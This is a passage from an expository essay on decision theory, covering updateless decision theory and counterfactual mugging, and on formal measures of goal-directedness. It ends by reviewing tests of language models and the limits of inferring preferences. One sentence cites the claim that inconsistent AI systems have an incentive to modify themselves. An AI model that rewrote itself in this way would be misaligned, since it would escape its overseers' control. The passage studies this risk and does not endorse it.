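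The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay when asked, although both would see the value of agreeing beforehand. An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because taking one box is good news about what it contains. Once the coin has landed tails, paying isn't good news about anything, since the agent already knows that it won't get the $10,000.

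### The absent-minded driver

A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. Leaving at the first gives him a payoff of 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. His policy therefore has a single entry, the probability p of continuing, which he may use twice. Its value is

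$$V(p)=(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2$$

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth 0.

When he reaches an exit, he might think again. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. If he is there, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is then

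$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p)$$

This peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. But a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who introduced the problem, took it to show that a forgetful agent can want to abandon its best plan even though its preferences haven't changed.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry objected that a driver at an exit controls only what he does there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed. Continuing is then worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages 1.6 when weighted by how likely he is to be at each. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6. Neither action is better, so he has no reason to change his plan.

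The earlier calculation changes his behaviour at both exits but keeps the probability of 0.6 that came from the old plan. Their calculation avoids this mistake. If he instead corrected that probability each time he changed his plan, he would settle on continuing with probability 4/9. Judged in advance, that plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, still less than 4/3. However, their calculation assumes that he could behave differently at the two exits, when a single entry in his policy determines what he does at both. And since exiting and continuing come out equal in value, it gives him no reason to exit exactly one time in three. He can find that figure by comparing whole policies, or by looking for the one plan that leaves him indifferent between the two actions.

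### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. In this theory, a decision algorithm S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. S treats the world as a program that runs S, perhaps in several places. For each possible output, S estimates how that program would run if S returned that output on X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility.

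S uses X to identify which entry of its policy it is filling in, not to rule out possible worlds. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100 and the program covers both results of the toss. If S pays, the agent ends with nothing in one case and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Both results still count towards the average after S sees the coin, so it pays.

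An agent of this kind can still learn. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. S states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic score rewards it for accuracy. The best function gives 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as a Bayesian agent would. Each prediction affects only its own score, so choosing the whole function in advance gives the same result as updating after each ball.

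Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one entry at a time. LessWrong describes the agent as still conditioning on its action when it calculates expected utility, but no longer on its observations. Dai later noticed that choosing entries separately can fail. Suppose somebody copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own label and answers A or B, without communicating with the other. If the answers differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

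| Function | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | 0 |
| A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2 | A | B | 10 |
| B if labelled 1, A if labelled 2 | B | A | 10 |
| Always B | B | B | 0 |

Under version 1.0, copy 1 evaluates only its own answer. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to say A or B, each answer has an expected payoff of $5. Copy 2 is in the same position, so if they break ties alphabetically, both say A and get nothing.

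Version 1.1 evaluates functions from inputs to outputs instead. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a function f as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where E is a way the world's programs might run and M(f, E) is how likely E is if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best function before it looks at X, and then returns that function's output for X. In the example, both copies find the same two best functions and take the first one in the table. Copy 1 then answers A and copy 2 answers B.

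Version 1.0 also succeeds if copy 1 already expects copy 2 to say B and copy 2 already expects copy 1 to say A. But somebody would have to build in those expectations, and choosing them well would mean comparing whole functions.

### Treating a whole policy as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter find a similar division within evidential decision theory. In their model, a hidden state can influence both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent's behaviour is evidence about the hidden state. An evidential agent can predict its next observation in two ways, given its history h and its next action a:

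$$\mu(o_t\mid h,a_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mu(o_t\mid h,a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})$$

The formula on the left uses only the next action as evidence. The one on the right also uses the policy the agent will follow from then until its last step, m. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting theories action-evidential and policy-evidential.

In one of their examples, a parasite infects half the population. It makes people sick, which costs them 10, and also makes them fond of cats. An agent can first visit a doctor, who charges 4 and cures any infection. If it stays away, it may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten is worth 1. Their probabilities give these results for 1,000 people who stay away:

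| | Meet no kitten | Meet a kitten and pet it | Meet a kitten and don't pet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy | 0 | 100 | 400 |

Both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet a kitten, because petting is a sign of infection, but they disagree about whether to see the doctor. The action-evidential agent reasons that if it doesn't go, it has a 40 per cent chance of meeting no kitten and being sick. Otherwise it will meet a kitten and refuse to pet it, in which case its chance of infection is 20/420. Not going is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (20/420) × (−10) ≈ −4.29. Going is worth −4, so the agent goes.

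The policy-evidential agent counts its future refusal as evidence from the start, so it leaves out the 180 people who pet a kitten. In the model, people who meet no kitten must also take a second action. This action has no effect and matches any given policy half the time, so the agent leaves out 200 of these 400 people too. Of the 620 people who remain, 220 are infected, so staying away is worth −10 × 220/620 ≈ −3.55, and the agent doesn't see the doctor.

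This result depends on the action that has no effect. Without it, 420 of the remaining 820 people would be infected, staying away would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. This happens because Everitt and colleagues represent a policy by the histories consistent with it, and the history of someone who never meets a kitten is consistent with any rule about kittens. One could instead condition on being someone who would refuse to pet a kitten. At the same rates, 100 of the infected people and 400 of the healthy ones would refuse. Staying away is then worth −2, and the agent stays away for the reason Everitt and colleagues intended.

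Causal theory doesn't divide in this way. If an agent sets its later actions by intervention, they aren't evidence about the hidden state, and they can't affect earlier observations. So intervening on the next action and intervening on the whole policy lead to the same prediction, as Everitt and colleagues prove. In the example, a causal agent would pet the kitten, so it values staying away at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.4 and goes to the doctor. The proof treats a policy as just a series of actions, so it doesn't apply to Barnett's graphs, where the policy is a separate cause.

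Using a whole policy as evidence is also different from committing to it. In another example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can look inside the closed box before choosing. The closed box may contain $1,000,000, the open box contains $1,000, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. The policy "look, then take one box" has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But once the agent has looked, it will prefer to take both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever it sees. Everitt and colleagues accept only policies that the agent would still choose at every later step, so their agent decides not to look. An agent using UDT 1.1 wouldn't choose again after looking, so it could look and still take one box.

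### Acting against what one knows

The main objection to choosing whole policies is that it makes agents ignore what they know. After tails, the agent pays $100 even though it is certain that it won't receive $10,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He holds that the rational choice is to take both, because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000 and almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory he criticises, hold that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent.

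Everitt and colleagues also think that getting the most utility is what counts, but which choice does best by this standard depends on whom we compare. If we compare only people who can see a million dollars in the box, those who take both boxes do better, but those who would take one box do better across everyone who plays the game.

Kosoy and Appel hold an agent responsible only for histories that the world has really computed, because an agent's memories can be false. False memories are a problem here too, because an agent has to trust its memory to learn.

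Even an agent with a perfect memory may be unable to correct its mistakes. Suppose the umbrella carrier believes that on sunny days somebody fines her 5 if she would have carried an umbrella in the rain. "Carry only in rain" is then worth 8.8 − 0.7 × 5 = 5.3, while never carrying an umbrella is still worth 7. So she will leave her umbrella at home when it rains, and getting wet will give her no evidence about whether the fine exists.

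Defenders of whole-policy choice reply that an agent that chooses one action at a time has reason to restrict its own later choices. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent can pay $300,000, before the predictor makes his prediction, for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs because it expects to end with $700,000 instead of $501,000. An agent that would take one box anyway doesn't need to spend the $300,000. According to LessWrong's entry, AI systems with this kind of inconsistency have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky.

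A critic can accept all this and still refuse to pay after tails. Wishing one had made a commitment is different from having made it, and an agent that first hears of the game after the toss never had the chance to commit. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* partly agrees with the critic, since it treats paying as something like cooperation with one's past self and regards that as a consideration from outside decision theory.

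Barnett argues that refusing to condition on some observations is a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances. For example, a lender needs a borrower to keep her promise to repay even after she has the money, when repaying may no longer benefit her. This is a good reason to want such a disposition, though it is strongest when somebody has relied on the promise.

The replies also don't specify when "in advance" is. The $4,950 figure uses the probabilities from before the toss, but a programmer who had already seen tails would write an agent that refuses. A comment on Dai's post suggests that an agent should return whatever its creator would have put in a complete table of the best outputs. This would make "in advance" the time of programming, but it is hard to see why what the creator knew then should override what the agent has learned since.

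### Policies as options

Whether a whole policy is something an agent can choose depends on what counts as an option. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, starts from the idea that an agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right, but someone who has fallen out of a helicopter can't avoid the ground. Schwarz represents options as propositions and suggests three conditions:

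- **Ability:** The agent can make every option true.
- **Cover:** For anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would bring it about if the agent chose it.
- **Maximality:** No option follows logically from another option.

The third condition prevents a whole policy and its separate entries from both being options in the same decision. The policy "carry only in rain" entails the entry "carry if it rains", so if the policy is an option, the entry is not.

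The Ability condition is harder for a policy to meet. Before the toss, an agent can make "I pay on tails" true if it can bind itself, perhaps by signing a contract or rewriting its code. If it will decide again after the toss, no decision it makes beforehand will bring about the payment, so the policy is not an option. After the coin lands tails, the agent can decide whether to pay, but it can no longer decide what it does on heads.

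Whether one of Dai's two copies can choose a whole policy depends on what else changes when it decides. Under the causal rule, copy 1 controls only its own answer, so the policy "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2" is not an option for it. Under the functional rule, both answers are outputs of one program, and the whole policy could be an option.

Schwarz also thinks that an option should not include information the agent is unsure of. Suppose someone finds a shrub whose berries are either blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Even if they are blueberries, "eat a blueberry" is not one of her options, because evaluating it would leave out the risk of poison. She should consider "eat a berry from this shrub" instead. A whole function may be too specific in the same way, since it includes an answer from copy 2 that copy 1 may be unsure about. But "answer A" leaves out information the copies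 need in order to coordinate. Schwarz finds that leaving out what the agent doesn't know often conflicts with distinguishing all its available acts.

One possible solution is to treat an agent's options as inner acts of trying, intending or deciding, a view that Schwarz considers but does not find fully satisfactory. In counterfactual mugging, an agent could then choose "intend to pay on tails" before the toss. However, the predictor rewards agents that would actually pay, so an agent that would abandon this intention after tails earns nothing.

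A programmer can set every entry of a policy at once by writing the program, so whole policies meet the Ability condition for her, even when they don't meet it for the program.

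## What comparison with other policies shows about goals and intelligence

A programmer who sets every entry of a policy usually has a purpose in mind. Someone who sees only the finished program can try to infer that purpose by comparing its policy with others that could have been inside the same boundary. If few of these policies would have done as well by some standard, the program is good at meeting that standard, and meeting it may be the program's goal.

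### How rare a good policy is

*PreDCA* presents Kosoy's measure of how well a program G serves a utility function U:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[U(B,\pi)\ge U(B,G^{*})\bigr]$$

Here ξ is the baseline distribution over policies. The expression after the logarithm is the probability that a policy drawn at random from ξ does at least as well as the program's actual policy G*. Each time that probability halves, the score goes up by one bit.

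*PreDCA* gives the correct formula, but the explanation beside it reverses the inequality and describes the probability that a random policy has worse utility. On that reading, the worst umbrella policy would get an infinite score, because no policy is worse.

The table gives the scores of the four umbrella policies for two baselines. The first makes all four equally likely. The second favours fixed habits, giving "always carry" and "never carry" a probability of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each.

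| Policy | Value | Chance that a random policy does as well, uniform ξ | g, uniform ξ | g, ξ favouring habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry only in rain | 8.8 | 1/4 | 2 | 3.32 |
| Never carry | 7.0 | 2/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Always carry | 6.7 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Carry only in sun | 4.9 | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |

The score depends only on how the policies rank. "Never carry" would still get 1 bit if it were worth 8.7 instead of 7.0, although it would then be almost as good as the best policy.

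Moving the boundary also changes the scores. When Ann lies half the time, never carrying an umbrella is Ben's best policy, so it scores 2 bits if the boundary encloses only him. The same behaviour scores 1 bit if the boundary encloses both of them and ξ is uniform over the four umbrella policies.

A problem with a uniform baseline is that the score grows with the length of the interaction, even when the rule stays just as simple. Over two days, "carry only in rain" has 6 entries that affect behaviour. A policy that fills in each entry at random has to match all 6 to do as well, so the score rises from 2 bits to 6. Over three days it is 14 bits. By the same reasoning, a rock treated as choosing whether to move would get a very high score for staying put for a thousand steps.

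One remedy is to make ξ favour simple policies by giving each policy π a weight of 2^(−K(π)), where K(π) is the length in bits of the shortest program for π. A policy drawn from ξ then matches G* with a probability of at least 2^(−K(G*)), so g can't exceed K(G*). The rock's score is therefore at most the few bits needed to specify the policy of staying put.

### Working back to a goal

To infer what an agent wants, *PreDCA* weighs how well the agent serves each possible utility function against how complicated that function is:

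$$\Pr[U]\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}[U(B,\pi)\ge U(B,G^{*})]}=2^{\,g(G\mid U)-K(U)}$$

Suppose one utility function takes 50 bits to describe and the agent scores 80 on it, while another takes 70 bits and the agent scores 90. Subtracting the description length from the score gives 30 for the first and 20 for the second, so the first is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable.

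The difference g − K(U) also measures how much of an agent a program is. Kosoy's proposed AI system needs this measure because infinitely many programs could have produced the behaviour it observes in a possible user. It picks the program with the largest difference. It also rejects any candidate whose g is far above the human range, which could help it avoid mistaking a much more intelligent system for its user.

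The complexity penalty prevents everything, even a table, from counting as an agent. For any program G, there is a utility function that equals 1 if the policy is G* and 0 otherwise. No other policy does as well, so g is as high as it can be, which is at most K(G*) if the baseline favours simple policies. But this contrived utility function takes about as many bits to describe, since G* can be recovered from it by checking which actions it rewards. The difference between g and the complexity of the utility function is therefore about zero.

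This argument depends on the simple-policy baseline. With a uniform ξ, the rock's score for staying put grows with every step while the description of the goal hardly gets longer, so the rock would look like a strongly motivated agent. *PreDCA* describes ξ only as the policies an agent could have had, which leaves the choice of baseline open.

### Policies that take hard work

Measuring complexity only by program length creates a further problem. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every line of play and picking the best move. If a goal and an environment both have short descriptions, so does the best policy for them, and the difference between the policy's complexity and the goal's can never be large.

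Kosoy had dealt with this in an earlier version of the measure, which also counts the cost of computation. There the cost C combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory it uses when it runs, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, as in training. Times enter as logarithms, so that searching through all strings of n bits costs about as much as writing n bits into the program. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior belief about the environment, ζ, such that every policy π′ satisfies

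$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\;\Rightarrow\;C(\pi')\ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g$$

The D term measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments. Any policy that does as well as π must have a complexity at least g greater than the goal's complexity plus the D term. If the goal's complexity is 20, the D term is 30, and the simplest policy that does as well has complexity 400, then g is 350. If no finite machine can do as well, g is infinite and the policy is "perfectly goal-directed".

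The two versions are closely related. If ξ gives each policy a weight of 2 to the power −C(π), the later score g(G|U) is roughly the smallest C(π) among policies that do as well. Subtracting the values of C for the goal and the prior then gives the earlier score.

Kosoy first thought that the definition would be empty unless it accounted for the computing resources a program uses, but later corrected this. A version based on program length alone still makes sense, because AIXI's policy is uncomputable and so no program of any length can match it.

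A critic tested the definition with a contrived reward function. A short piece of code can turn any policy into a reward function that rewards following it, and can turn that reward function back into the policy. The policy can therefore never be much more complex than the reward function, which seemed to mean that no policy could have a high score. Kosoy answered that this is true only of the reward function built from the policy, which gives a g of about zero. Another reward function may be far simpler than the best policy for it, as the rules of chess are far simpler than a fast program that plays well. The definition requires only that some such reward function exist, so the contrived one does not rule out a high score.

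She also offered several conjectures, two of which bear directly on inferring goals:

- **Intelligence is unlikely to arise by chance.** If one draws deterministic policies at random, their average intelligence is at most about proportional to the cost of the random process that produced them.
- **Intelligent agents have well-defined goals.** If two pairs of goal and prior both explain a sufficiently intelligent policy, then the best policy for one pair is almost the best for the other.

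The second conjecture would matter most, but Kosoy came to think her formal statement of it was false. Another version might hold. A critic objected that even if the conjecture were true, two different utility functions could have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to serve the unknown goal, which doesn't always require identifying it. An AI system might see a person doing as well as possible with limited computing power, and work out what would serve the same goal with more computing power.

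### Intelligence with the reward given

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids the question of what the agent wants by supplying the reward. It adds up the agent's value in every computable environment, weighted by simplicity:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

There is no ξ here, because a policy's score doesn't depend on how other policies would have done. AIXI has the highest possible score, since it chooses its policy to maximise this kind of sum.

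Like AIXI, the measure is sensitive to the choice of programming language. In the example of the safe and risky buttons, changing the language alone reversed which policy did better, so it can also reverse which policy counts as more intelligent. In extreme cases, the top-scoring agent always takes the same action, because the chosen language makes it simple to describe an environment where any other action leads to permanently low reward.

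Kosoy claims that changing the language shifts her own measure by at most a constant. This is an advantage for a policy with a very high score, but the constant could easily be larger than the score of a policy like an umbrella carrier's.

Legg and Hutter's measure also doesn't capture how competently an agent pursues goals other than reward. A machine that is superb at making paperclips would score badly if it ignored the reward. Kosoy's measure uses whichever goal makes the policy most impressive, so it could give such a machine a high score.

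### Goals as predictions

On Dennett's view, it is useful to treat a system as an agent if doing so helps to predict it. A falling stone "wants to reach the ground", but this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which picks the best action for some goal except for occasional random mistakes. If M_g is the probability that the agent explanation gives to the observed actions, averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the corresponding figure for devices, then with equal prior odds

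$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible devices were the about 10¹⁴ rules that choose a direction based on the last move and whatever is directly ahead. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

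| Movement | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

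The odds in favour of an agent were more than 900 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to a balloon. For the triangle that changed direction, the agent explanation scored better than the device explanation only because it allowed the goal to change. When the goal was fixed, the agent explanation scored 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation's score.

The method gave the random triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device. But guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The method compares only two explanations, so one of them got a high probability even though both were bad. Similarly, the triangle that turned at walls might have counted as an agent if "avoid walls" had been on the list of goals.

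Orseau and colleagues face the same problem with computation as Kosoy. If only description length counts, a device can include a general planning program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length. If computing time also counts, except for the planning in the agent explanation, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals, though the factor of two doesn't follow from the theory.

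Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the graded measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, drops the rival explanation and compares the goal with random guessing. For each level of performance that an agent with utility function U could reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision among n actions, these policies and the measure are

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid o)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid o,a]}$$

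$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid o)-\log\tfrac1n\Bigr]$$

β describes how reliably the agent chooses better actions. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it makes fewer mistakes, especially serious ones. The measure takes the score for the β that best predicts the real policy and subtracts the score for guessing uniformly. If there are several decisions, it adds up the results.

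A mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average log probability it gives the mouse's actions is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

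Applied to the umbrella policies, this gives quite different results from g:

| Policy | g with uniform ξ (bits) | Maximum entropy goal-directedness (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry only in rain | 2 | 0.69 |
| Never carry | 1 | 0.003 |
| Always carry | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| Carry only in sun | 0 | 0.69 |

If we assume someone wants comfort, we predict that they will carry an umbrella in the rain and not in the sun. This assumption is almost no help in predicting someone who ignores the weather, but with a negative β it perfectly predicts someone who always does the wrong thing. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad results are no more likely to be an accident than consistently good ones. They add that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random.

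Their experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which an agent must reach a goal square without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They measured goal-directedness towards the true reward and, separately, towards whatever reward a neural network found to fit the behaviour best. For an agent that acted at random 10 per cent of the time, the scores were 2.4 and 26.1 respectively. They fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at 50 per cent, and both were below 0.1 at 90 per cent.

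The agent usually acted well but scored only 2.4, probably because of the kind of mistake it made. The measure is based on the assumption that an agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, but this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size:

| Goal squares | Towards the true reward | Towards the best-fitting reward |
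|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that when a goal is easier to reach, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The figures mostly support this, although the score rises again at four squares. The scores in the other column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. So the goal that best predicts an agent's behavior may be narrower than the one it was serving.

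The results depend on which variables the utility function may use. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so the measure isn't very informative about a language model if the only variable is the text it produces. If the variables leave out what an agent cares about, the agent's score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

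### Tests on language models

An agent can fail because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by changing the set of policies used for comparison. If R is the agent's return on a task, π₀ a policy that acts at random, and Π_c the policies with the agent's own level of ability, they define

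$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model with poor ability can still score 1 by using all the ability it has.

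Everitt and colleagues estimated the 18 cm by first having each model measure a single block with a noisy instrument, with no limit on the number of readings. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and picks the two blocks with the tallest estimated heights. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025 on this task and three others, with three to five blocks.

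Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little.

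These models are several generations old, so the scores are more useful for showing how the method works than for describing current systems. The method also assumes that performance on small tasks shows what a model can do, but a model might make less effort on those too. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring in pursuit of that goal, but the test would count this as a lack of goal-directedness.

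Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal on text maps that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and varied in how many walls they had. Its moves got worse as the maps got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

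Adding a key had a larger effect. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On maps with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same maps without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

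They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, reasoning that a bad move might be a good one on a mistaken map. The reconstructed map had about 70 per cent of the squares right, and usually showed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one.

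This is some evidence that the model was pursuing the goal with an imprecise picture of its surroundings, but part of the agreement may be coincidence. On an open map, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move will often fit a wrong map by chance. Agreement was 88 per cent on fairly open maps but only 37 per cent in mazes, where usually just one direction is right. Changing the model's activity at a single layer also didn't change its moves, so the experiments don't establish that the model uses the map the researchers found.

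### Why behaviour doesn't determine goals

Both of these tests supply the goal in the prompt. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what goes wrong when the goal is not given. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

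For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. A person who carries an umbrella only in the rain fits all of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry and not carry things needlessly | Chooses the best action |
| To get wet and carry things needlessly | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows the umbrella rule whatever the reward |
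| To follow the umbrella rule | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the result assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. A mistake can also be serious. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits the observations and makes the system's regret at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Given the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, a short program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then build the description in the third or fourth row from that policy. Each of these descriptions is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The description in the second row is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about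 as simple as the first. The proof requires a programming language in which these steps are short, as they are in any ordinary one.

They also argue that the true explanation of a human being is much longer than the simplest one. It would have to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and change their minds when somebody asks in a different way. This part is a conjecture, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Even if the true explanation were among the simplest, we could not use simplicity to pick it out from the others.

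Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which one can't learn from observation. Each of the measures adds some:

| Measure | Assumed link between goal and behaviour | What rules out contrived goals |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's g | The agent does better than most policies in ξ | The cost K(U) of a complicated goal |
| Kosoy's earlier version | Only costly policies could do as well | The combined cost of the goal and the prior |
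| Legg and Hutter's measure | The agent seeks reward | The environment supplies the reward |
| Agent or device | The agent chooses the best action, apart from random mistakes | A short list of goals, or a preference for simple ones |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | The agent is less likely to make expensive mistakes | The utility function may use only chosen variables |
| Tests on language models | Results on small tasks show ability, or a reconstructed map shows beliefs | The prompt states the goal |

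Kosoy's measure deals with all three strange descriptions of the umbrella carrier. If she wanted to get wet, her policy would be the worst of the four and would score zero. If she wanted nothing, every policy would do equally well, and hers would again score zero. If she wanted only to follow her rule, the length of that goal's description would cancel the score. The measure works this way because Kosoy assumes that agents try to do well, and looks for the goal whose score exceeds its description length by the most. Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest total description instead. Kosoy's rule is reasonable, but the person's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer it.

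Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a goal and its opposite exactly the same score, because β can be negative. Wanting to stay dry, for example, scores the same as wanting to get wet. To choose between them, we have to assume that people usually act in their own favour.

Systematic mistakes are harder to handle for all the measures that infer goals. Suppose the umbrella carrier forgets her umbrella every Monday because she is in a hurry. A utility function that includes a dislike of umbrellas on Mondays fits her behaviour better than one that doesn't. If including this dislike adds 10 bits to K(U) and more than 10 bits to g, someone using Kosoy's formula will conclude that she wants to get wet on Mondays. A longer record makes this worse if each further Monday adds to the score of the wrong goal. An AI system that relied on the result would leave her umbrella at home on Mondays.
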